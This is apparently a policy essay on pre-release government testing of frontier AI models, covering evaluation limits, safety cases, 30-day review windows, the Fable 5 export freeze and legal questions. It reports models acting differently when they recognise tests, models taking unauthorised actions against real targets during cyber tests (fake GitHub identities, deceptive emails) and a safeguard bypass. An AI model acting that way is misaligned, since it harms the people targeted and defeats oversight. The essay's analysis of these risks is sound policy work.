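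But 29 variants of one model, all made by the same method, are closer to one example than to 29. The builders can also plant only the dangers they have thought of. Kaur adds that if a real model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the testers' success with the built model will make their methods look better than they are. Failing such a trial is therefore stronger evidence about a protocol than passing it. The trial still seems the most practical way to make Hassabis's condition more concrete, especially if examiners also rerun their tests on the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 to see whether the tests would have flagged those models.

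### Deciding on imperfect evidence

If no score can settle whether a model is safe, an examiner could certify how its developer works. The Council on Foreign Relations piece recommends certifying processes and continuous monitoring instead of snapshots of a model. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies that an examiner could inspect, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies covered when or how often to evaluate models, but only seven covered how to bring out a model's full abilities, the step that most affects the score.

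METR has also tried assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an assessment can cover internal deployment, and it doesn't lapse whenever a developer updates a model. But a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model, and certifying the developer's process gives an examiner no grounds for blocking that model. Process certification would work better as a condition for operating as a frontier developer than as a test for each release.

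A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular model is safe enough for a stated use. For a weak model, the developer might argue that it can't hack well enough to matter and support this with capability tests. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. For a model like Astra, the developer would have to accept that the ability exists and argue that filters, account monitoring and quick responses to abuse keep the risk low. The developer has to make the argument, and the examiner looks for its weakest step. Outsiders have some practice at this, since METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

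Safety cases are most likely to mislead when several pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose a filter misses one attack in ten and account monitoring also misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both. If the same disguise defeats both, one in ten does. An examiner who reads two reassuring test reports might easily assume the figure is one in 100. A safety case also replaces a disputed score with a judgement on which two competent examiners could disagree. Still, it would make the developer write down assumptions that a single score does not show, which is a considerable advantage.

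Lawmakers could also bind developers only where the tests are strongest, which is in cyber capability, because testers can check whether a model found the flag or took over the network. A law could require developers to release a model to trusted partners first if it completes a realistic attack, without treating a model that fails to complete one as safe. This approach makes the June order's narrow focus on hacking easier to defend. But biological weapons would get weaker controls because examiners can't safely check whether a model's instructions would work, even though the harm could be much greater.

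A flawed test may still be better than none, and Kaur's decision rule shows when. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, a regulator should hold back any model with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. For example, a regulator might face 200 models, ten of them dangerous, with a test that correctly classifies 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 90 per cent of the acceptable ones.

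| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 dangerous models | 9 | 1 |
| 190 acceptable models | 19 | 171 |

Without the test, the regulator would have to hold back all 200 models, because each has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. For models that pass, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, so the regulator can release them. But 19 of the 28 models that fail are harmless. Failing them is tolerable if it leads to another two weeks of testing, and much harder to defend if it leads to an indefinite ban. The example also assumes that the regulator knows the test's error rates, which nobody has measured for most current tests.

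A weak test could be worse than none if people took a pass as proof of safety and stopped taking precautions. Examiners can reduce that risk by publishing a result's limits alongside it. For instance, they could report that a model gave no harmful answers in 520 attempts on AdvBench, but that its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as one in 174.

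## How long a review takes and what the delay costs

With more time, examiners could narrow some of these uncertainties by giving a model more tokens, reading more transcripts and trying more attacks. But each extra week of testing delays public access by a week. The June order and Hassabis's plan both set a maximum of 30 days.

### Where the 30 days came from

Neither the White House's order nor Hassabis's essay explains the number, which looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The website Tech Jack Solutions relays a claim that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted 14 days, but notes that the White House had not confirmed it.

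The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. The draft's 90 days came before a model's "wider release", according to Gizmodo, while the signed order's 30 days come before trusted partners get the model. If "wider release" meant release to the public, and partners have the model for five weeks before the public does, the government's head start over the public fell from 90 days to 65.

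Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, which fits within 30 days. Studies in which people work on a biology task with a model's help take longer, and Anthropic had to run them for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot. An outside examiner could also test an earlier snapshot if it got one early, but officials have reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch.

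Testing can also go wrong. Nolan reports that in July AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other things, the models created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers didn't fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. An examiner who finds something like this on day 20 of a 30-day review must choose between investigating it and finishing the other tests. AISI had more freedom, at least with Mythos 5, because trusted partners had been using that model since 9 June and no release was waiting on the result.

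### How long the reviews of 2026 lasted

For the best-documented cases of 2026, the available dates cover the whole episode but don't show how many days examiners had working access. They suggest that the government was involved for roughly two weeks in each case: before the announcement of Mythos Preview, before the wide release of GPT-5.6, and after the release of Fable 5.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the company announced it. If Dave Kasten is right that the US government learned of the model about a month after staff got it, federal examiners had at most about 12 days to review it before the announcement.

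Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, after working on it with the government, according to Forlini (2026) in *Baffling*. That puts the delay at about 14 days, but testing had started earlier, since METR also examined the model in June. OpenAI complied with the request but said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", The Journal reported.

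Fable 5 was reviewed after release. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, and the export-control directive arrived on 12 June, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Some of that time probably went on negotiation. But if one reported weakness can take two weeks to resolve, a 30-day review that finds three or four will be hard to finish on time.

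Outsiders can't easily tell which models have gone through the White House framework since August, because the June order doesn't require developers to disclose whether they took part. The dates rule out some possibilities, since officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 28 days later, and GPT-6 Astra followed two days after that, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

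Fable 5.1 therefore can't have had a full 30-day review that began after the meeting, and Astra could have had one only if it began on the day of the meeting. Either company might have started earlier, perhaps under its separate testing agreement with CAISI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that Astra went first to selected organisations and that paying customers would get access "in the coming days". Unless those organisations had already seen an earlier version, they had very little time to fix anything before the public got the model, though OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

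### One model under four designs

Suppose a developer finishes a model and its own tests on day 0. The examiners need 30 days, and the developer wants to give trusted partners the model five weeks before the public. OpenAI's blueprint sets no deadline, so suppose Congress also chooses 30 days.

| Design | Earliest public release the text allows | Public release in this example | What the text leaves open |
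| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June order | Day 0, because review is voluntary | Day 65 | How long partners have the model |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Day 0 | Day 35 or day 65 | Whether giving a model to partners counts as "release" |
| Hassabis, mandatory stage | The day the model passes | Day 35 or day 65, if it passes on day 30 | Any time limit for a verdict |
| OpenAI's blueprint, once evaluation is mandatory | The day CAISI finishes or its deadline passes | Day 35 | The length of the deadline |
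| Anthropic's framework | Day 0, with a system card if one is required | Day 35 | How much time an evaluator needs |

The June order and OpenAI's blueprint differ by 30 days because of when testing partners get the model, not how long anyone spends testing. Under the order, the government gets it before the partners, while OpenAI wants developers to be free to share a model with partners "before or alongside" CAISI's review. In the example, OpenAI's approach lets the partners start on day 0, and they are still working when CAISI finishes. Anthropic's framework gives the same date as OpenAI's blueprint because its evaluator reviews the developer's models regularly, and no release has to wait for the next review.

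Running the two stages at the same time saves a month without shortening either one, but it also gives more people access to the model before it has been examined. About 40 to 50 organisations had Mythos Preview that spring, and Anthropic was investigating reports of unauthorised access to it, according to Particle News' *US will test frontier AI before release as security reviews expand*. A reasonable compromise would be to give partners access after the examiners' first two weeks, if the examiners have found nothing alarming. In the example, the public would then get the model on day 49.

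### When reviews overlap

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If each had needed a 30-day review just before release, the first two reviews would have overlapped by nine days and the second and third by six. A review of Astra, a rival company's model, would have overlapped with the review of Fable 5.1 for 28 days, so examiners would have spent nearly all of August on the strongest new models from both companies.

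Google's pace in the autumn was faster still. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Suppose the four had been ready for review 16 days apart, and a single team of examiners had taken them one at a time:

| Model | Ready for review | Review by one team | Total wait |
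| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Day 0 | Days 0 to 30 | 30 days |
| Second | Day 16 | Days 30 to 60 | 44 days |
| Third | Day 32 | Days 60 to 90 | 58 days |
| Fourth | Day 48 | Days 90 to 120 | 72 days |

Sacks warned about this queue. But with two teams, each of these models would wait exactly 30 days, because a team would always be free when the next model arrived. The queue comes from having too few examiners, and hiring more would be fairly cheap. Khan reads the June draft of the Great American AI Act as implying roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Spread over 36 reviews, that is about $2.8 million each, though CAISI has other work to pay for and may struggle to find the people, whatever it offers to pay.

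### Which updates need another review

Reviewing fewer models would also shorten the queue. By Anthropic's account, two of its four summer releases were not advances on its best model. The system card for Sonnet 5 says the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and the card for Opus 5 says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

The June order might cover both anyway. It sets an absolute threshold for hacking ability, so a model slightly weaker than Fable 5 could still exceed it, and the order has no rule for updates. Hassabis's plan has no rule for updates either. His standards body might replace some of its tests every quarter, so a model that passed in March could face new tests after a small update in May, and he doesn't say whether the earlier pass would still count.

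OpenAI proposes thresholds for re-evaluation but hasn't given any numbers. Anthropic's framework is the most specific, since it would require a new system card when a model is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would probably not need one, but Fable 5.1 probably would, since its system card describes it as advancing the frontier in coding and problem-solving. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, but it is limited to vetted users, and the rule applies only to models for general access.

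A developer might avoid the rule by making many small updates, as it might with OpenAI's thresholds, but the six-monthly risk reports would eventually show the total change.

For most updates, a short second review would be better than either a full one or none. OpenAI already does something similar internally. According to its *Safety overview*, it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra to check that they no longer worked, then tried new automated attacks. An outside examiner could repeat its own old attacks and main capability tests in perhaps a week, and open a full review only if the results had changed.

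### What a month of delay costs

If a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, a 30-day delay costs about $82 million. The loss may be lower if the developer knows about the wait in advance and can use it to prepare the launch. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider building the 30 days into their release timelines. An overnight freeze of a model that customers already rely on, as happened with Fable 5, does more damage per day.

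The commercial cost of a delay also depends heavily on whether competitors have to wait. Under a voluntary scheme, a rival can skip the review and win over customers who want the newest model. If every leading developer faces the same delay, fewer customers will leave, because rivals' new models will be delayed too. The commercial cost is therefore a better argument against asking some companies to wait than against requiring all of them to.

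During a review, users go without the new model's improvements over the one they already have, which may matter little to someone writing emails and a lot to a laboratory working on a disease. Hayes and colleagues also point to businesses that compete by adopting new models early. Such a business could spend two months competing with a rival that already has the model because the government accepted it as a trusted partner.

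Delay can even make users less safe if the new model behaves better than the old one. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so holding Astra back would have left people using a model more likely to misbehave. But some new models carry more alignment risk than their predecessors. Anthropic considered this risk very low for Sonnet 5, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A review would help determine whether an update had raised or lowered the risk.

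### How much of the lead over China

Neo Research estimated in June that the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro was three to six months behind the Western frontier. If American developers held back every model for 30 days and Chinese developers held back none, the gap between the models on sale would shrink to between two and five months. That would weaken American developers' position, particularly with foreign customers choosing between American and Chinese products. But the estimate covers only one model, and the gap may have changed since.

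The loss also doesn't grow with each release. A developer that finishes a model every 60 days and holds each one for 30 still releases a model every 60 days, so the public stays a month behind. Because the developer's research doesn't have to slow down, American companies would keep the same lead in the models they had built, although their lead in released models would shrink.

The limits on staff access during the government's review, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), could change this. If all work on the next model stopped for those 30 days, a 60-day cycle would become a 90-day cycle, and the developer would finish about four models a year instead of six. That is an extreme case, since staff could use the previous model. If losing the newest one slowed their work by a tenth, each review would delay the next model by three days, or about 18 days over a year of six models. Even this smaller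 delay would add up over the years, so anyone worried about China should probably care more about the staff limits than about the release date. People who fear that AI will speed up its own development might welcome the limits because they slow development.

### What early access gained defenders

The main benefit of holding a model back is giving defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Mythos Preview clearly helped defenders find flaws, but they fixed them much more slowly than they found them. Anthropic's public list had 217 fixes in November, an average of about 31 a month over the seven months since Project Glasswing began.

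At that rate, adding 30 days to a review would allow about 31 more recorded repairs while thousands of known flaws stayed open. The true number is probably higher, because companies may fix their own software without appearing on Anthropic's list, and maintainers may repair a flaw before anyone updates the entry. Even if nine in ten repairs went unrecorded, a month would not be nearly enough to clear the backlog, and a repair protects people only once they install it.

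The order in which maintainers make repairs matters more than a few extra days, because 30 repairs to widely used operating systems and browsers could prevent more harm than 1,000 repairs to obscure programs. The Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to set these priorities, and the White House has a companion programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, as Constantin reports.

Partners can also test the safeguards, but only if they get the version the public will use. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, on the same day that it released Fable 5 to everyone. Within three days of that release, Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If partners had had the finished version for a week before launch, Anthropic might have fixed the problem first and spared its customers more than two weeks without the model.

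## Who decides, and what stops the power being misused

When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, no law set out what the government should do next. Officials improvised twice that month, first with an export control that took two Anthropic models off the market, then with a request that held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both episodes ended within three weeks, but they show how American officials use power over a release without written rules.

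### The freeze of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute thought the rule could never have worked on a cloud service, because customers sign up with an email address and can easily disguise their location. The rule also didn't stop Americans from passing the models' answers to foreigners.

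Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to control access to an AI model, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the ban, because the ban also covered Canadians.

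The letter gave no details of the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of it. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

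Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow. The company said the tester had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. It also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, the government's early access did not prevent a crisis three days after release.

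Anthropic's later tests support its version. It reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. It also said that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that sent the letter, considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it named the models, so others could check its results. The government had at first given the company only verbal evidence. The Cato Institute also cites a security executive, Katie Moussouris, who thought the kind of information Fable produced was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers.

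On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, along with foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside examiners, and computing power for testing.

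No court decided whether the letter was legal. A three-week freeze can do a lot of damage and end before a judge rules on its legality. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded export-control law. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

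### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, not an order. On 26 June it previewed the model to a small group of partners, reportedly 20, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. The stated reason was security, particularly the model's hacking ability, although OpenAI said that in tests on two web browsers the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

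The request had no evident legal force. But Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had telephoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, and Altman had just seen what happened to Anthropic. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", and the company released the model two days later. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

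The official described the law correctly, since the June order disclaims any licensing power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this hardly matters when companies can see what happens to one that refuses. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

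The companies still accepted a role for government. Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI went along with the limited launch because it thought this was the quickest route to a general one, and it asked for a procedure it could use again.

Favouritism is harder to assess. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, the two were still in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. When Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later weakens the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, though OpenAI never had to withdraw a product customers were already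 using.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that the same secrecy would let officials, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly warns that an administration that controls a company's access to the market could demand changes to its model's answers. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect them without published criteria.

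### Five possible deciders

Congress could give the decision to a new agency, an existing security agency, an industry-funded body, licensed private evaluators or CAISI, but none of these options does well on every criterion.

| Decider | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Very strong on hacking, less so on biology or model behaviour | Independent of developers, but under the president's control | Can handle classified findings, but publishes little | Hard if the evidence is classified |
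| CAISI | Broad experience of testing models, few staff | No industry funding, but answers to the commerce secretary | Can publish some results and test in classified settings | None at present |
| New agency | Has to recruit almost everyone | Congress could protect its leaders from dismissal, within constitutional limits | Congress could set the rules | Courts, under ordinary administrative law |
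| Industry-funded body | Can offer competitive pay | Depends on the companies it judges | Needs clearances and government help | A supervising agency and then a court, if the law provides for it |
| Licensed private evaluators | Varies from one evaluator to another | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Confidentiality agreements limit what they publish | The licensing agency, if the law provides for it |

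The NSA's particular strength is comparing a model's methods with those of real foreign attackers. But the agency also breaks into foreign systems, so it may want to keep secret a flaw that everyone else would want repaired. A developer would struggle to contest a refusal if its lawyers lacked the clearance to read the evidence.

CAISI avoids some of these problems and has already tested many unreleased models. Its weakness is political. Lutnick, who signed the letter of 12 June, oversees CAISI's parent department, and the administration he serves in had replaced its first choice of CAISI director because that man had once worked for Anthropic. If CAISI's researchers did think well of Fable's original safeguards, their opinion either came too late or didn't prevail. A law could help by requiring CAISI to publish its technical findings, with classified details removed, before any official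 acts on them.

A new agency could have firmer legal protection, but it would be slow to start and might be slow to change its rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual steps for a major federal rule. The White House can take 90 days to review the proposal, the public then gets perhaps 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. That makes 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Hassabis wants a body that could revise its tests every quarter, which would allow two revisions in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, which seems essential for an agency that writes technical tests.

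The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argues that federal review is too slow for AI because the FAA can take five to nine years to review a new aircraft. A deadline written into the law would resolve most of this objection.

Industry funding would solve the staffing problem more quickly, but FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. Kahn reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief considered its fines so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

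Private evaluators have a similar problem if each developer picks its own. Random assignment and a common fund, which Anthropic has suggested, would help, but a private firm would still find it hard to order one of the world's richest companies to withhold a product.

The best arrangement probably separates testing from deciding. CAISI could run most of the tests, with the NSA helping to test for hacking ability and outside evaluators checking the methods. A named official would then decide whether to hold back the model and would have to defend that decision in court. An official who overruled the testers would have to do so openly.

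### Who should pay for standards and tests

The Council on Foreign Relations piece on a FINRA-style regulator names five unresolved questions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. On independence, it compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Giving the regulator's board more public than industry members helps, but may not be enough, because the public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

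The three writers would therefore divide the work into three separately funded parts. AI companies would not fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, and the writers suggest pairing RAND's experience of classified research with the Center for Democracy and Technology's civil-rights expertise.

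If a single industry-funded body wrote a biology test that a developer disliked, the developer could threaten to reduce its contribution. Under the divided system, it could stop paying for software that every evaluator uses, but this wouldn't affect the budget of the people who set the standard. The piece doesn't identify a neutral source of funding, though. Congress is the obvious one, but a legislator or president who disliked a standard could then threaten the budget of the people who set it. Guaranteeing their funding for several years would reduce that risk.

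To secure access, the same multiyear agreements would cover companies' financial commitments and their promises to provide models, including those in internal use, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. The proposal also includes stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators wouldn't treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

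On national security, they want the rules for handling secrets settled before examiners receive any. A small group with security clearances would pass on what the government knows about real threats but would not write the tests. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would also get confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see details of the most dangerous capabilities. This is much better than classifying the whole process, because a public rating would at least show that officials had reviewed a model. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had.

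Foreign governments and the American public may question the review's legitimacy. The writers propose reserving seats for allies and public-interest groups, and protecting funding to study effects on rights such as privacy. This broader remit might win more trust, but it would also give a small staff more to do in the same 30 days, so it would be sensible to keep the rights studies separate from any decision to block a release. The writers also recommend telling people plainly that early measurement results are provisional.

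None of these remedies lets a developer appeal. This matters little while the body only publishes findings, but a binding regime would need an appeals process.

### Rules that suit the companies that help write them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In this debate, people use the term for two nearly opposite problems. The rules may be so demanding that only the biggest companies can afford to comply, or so lenient that those companies barely have to change what they do.

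The first worry is more common. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that because Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing, a law requiring it would cost the company little but impose large new costs on smaller rivals, universities and open-source projects. The article also connects Amodei's proposals with Anthropic's preparations to sell shares, since a reputation for safety may attract investors.

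The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of the organisations the Fudan article refers to. Anthropic's motives may still be partly commercial, but that doesn't show the rule would harm small firms.

Exemptions work less well for a company about to cross the threshold. If compliance costs $30 million a year, a developer with $490 million in revenue, just under Anthropic's $500 million threshold, has a reason to delay growing or to sell itself to a larger company that has already paid. Duties that increase gradually with size, as in the FRONTIER Act's three tiers, weaken this incentive. Smaller companies may also need practical help, since a developer with 80 employees probably couldn't station experts in Washington during testing, as OpenAI could while CAISI tested GPT-5.6.

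Thresholds that exempt startups do not prevent the second kind of capture, in which the largest developers persuade the examiner to use easy tests that a dangerous model could pass. This risk deserves more attention than it gets, because examiners depend on the companies for models, computing power and technical advice. After the freeze, Anthropic promised to contribute tests and tools that the government could use on every developer. The offer is helpful, but an examiner that relied mainly on Anthropic's tests might miss the same dangers Anthropic had missed, so it should take tests from several sources.

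### What existing powers allow

Export controls are the strongest power the government has used so far, and they are much better suited to controlling a model's weights (its trained parameters) than its answers. A company that sends weights abroad, or gives a foreign employee a copy, transfers the technology itself, while an ordinary customer receives only the model's answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Under the export rules, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. The Commerce Department might answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote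 use of cloud software as outside the controls, as Mayer Brown notes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had that authority already.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some dangerous answers from a model, such as instructions for building attack software, might qualify. But the letter of 12 June restricted the models as a whole, so the department would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers.

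Even a lawful export control would be a poor way to control releases. It applies to foreigners, so a developer that could reliably check citizenship could keep serving Americans. Export rules also generally don't cover software that its maker has published for anyone to use, as LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains, so the government has the least power over open-weight models.

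Emergency powers have similar gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many dealings with foreigners, but an amendment protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act lets a president prioritize government contracts and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) found no part of the Act that comfortably supports forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting. LawAI thought the published legal arguments against Biden's reporting rule were weak, but concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

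Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the president. Developers that wanted to slow down together, as Hassabis suggests they might have to, could perhaps rely on this defence without waiting for Congress.

Recent Supreme Court decisions make a statute close to essential for mandatory approval. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could settle a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A rule that could keep the most valuable AI products off the market would surely count as a major question. According to Mark and Scher, Congress wouldn't have to describe every test, but it would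 have to make clear that the agency could restrict releases. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes a security executive who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what the executive branch could do without Congress. The June freeze shows that officials can exceed that limit for a few weeks before anyone stops them.

### Whether a gate restricts speech in advance

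A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking or publishing instead of holding them responsible afterwards. The Center for Data Innovation argues that requiring approval for AI models would break with this tradition. It notes that a much narrower system, which requires former national security officials to submit their books for review, has produced years of disputes over delays and lawful speech.

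The first difficulty is whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A district court agreed that his source code, which people can read and discuss, was protected speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another court protected source code but allowed judges to consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld limits on a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the limits targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

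Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write to train a model, but not the model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers that mainly control what a machine does, and nobody reads them to learn what a developer thinks. A model's answers are harder to exclude from protection, since people use them to speak and to learn.

Barthold (2026) reads the cases much more broadly in *AI + 1A*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, so the right to information can't depend on who produced it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognised editorial choices by online platforms, and Barthold compares these with a developer's choice of training data and guardrails. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide doubted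 that words strung together by a language model were speech, but the case settled before a higher court could rule.

On Barthold's reading, mandatory approval before release would keep lawful information from the public. His examples are mostly rules about what chatbots may tell people, such as bans on expert advice. Testing whether a model can break into a power grid has less to do with the exchange of ideas, but blocking the model's release would also block its answers about history and medicine. A law would be safer if the agency had to allow the model's release once the developer had fixed a specified danger.

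If courts do treat a gate as a limit on speech, the standard it must meet will depend on the kind of limit. A government that wanted to ban the publication of AI research would probably have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher take this very demanding standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A district court found a threat of such harm in 1979, when it temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the case became moot after a newspaper published similar material.

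They think a licensing system for models would face an easier one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed advance review of films only with strong procedural protections. As Mark and Scher summarise the later law, a licensing system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and government must justify a refusal. Courts might not require all of this if a rule is unrelated to the content of speech. But tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons examine what it says, so a careful legislator would include every protection. If judges decided that the rule was based on content, government would also have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

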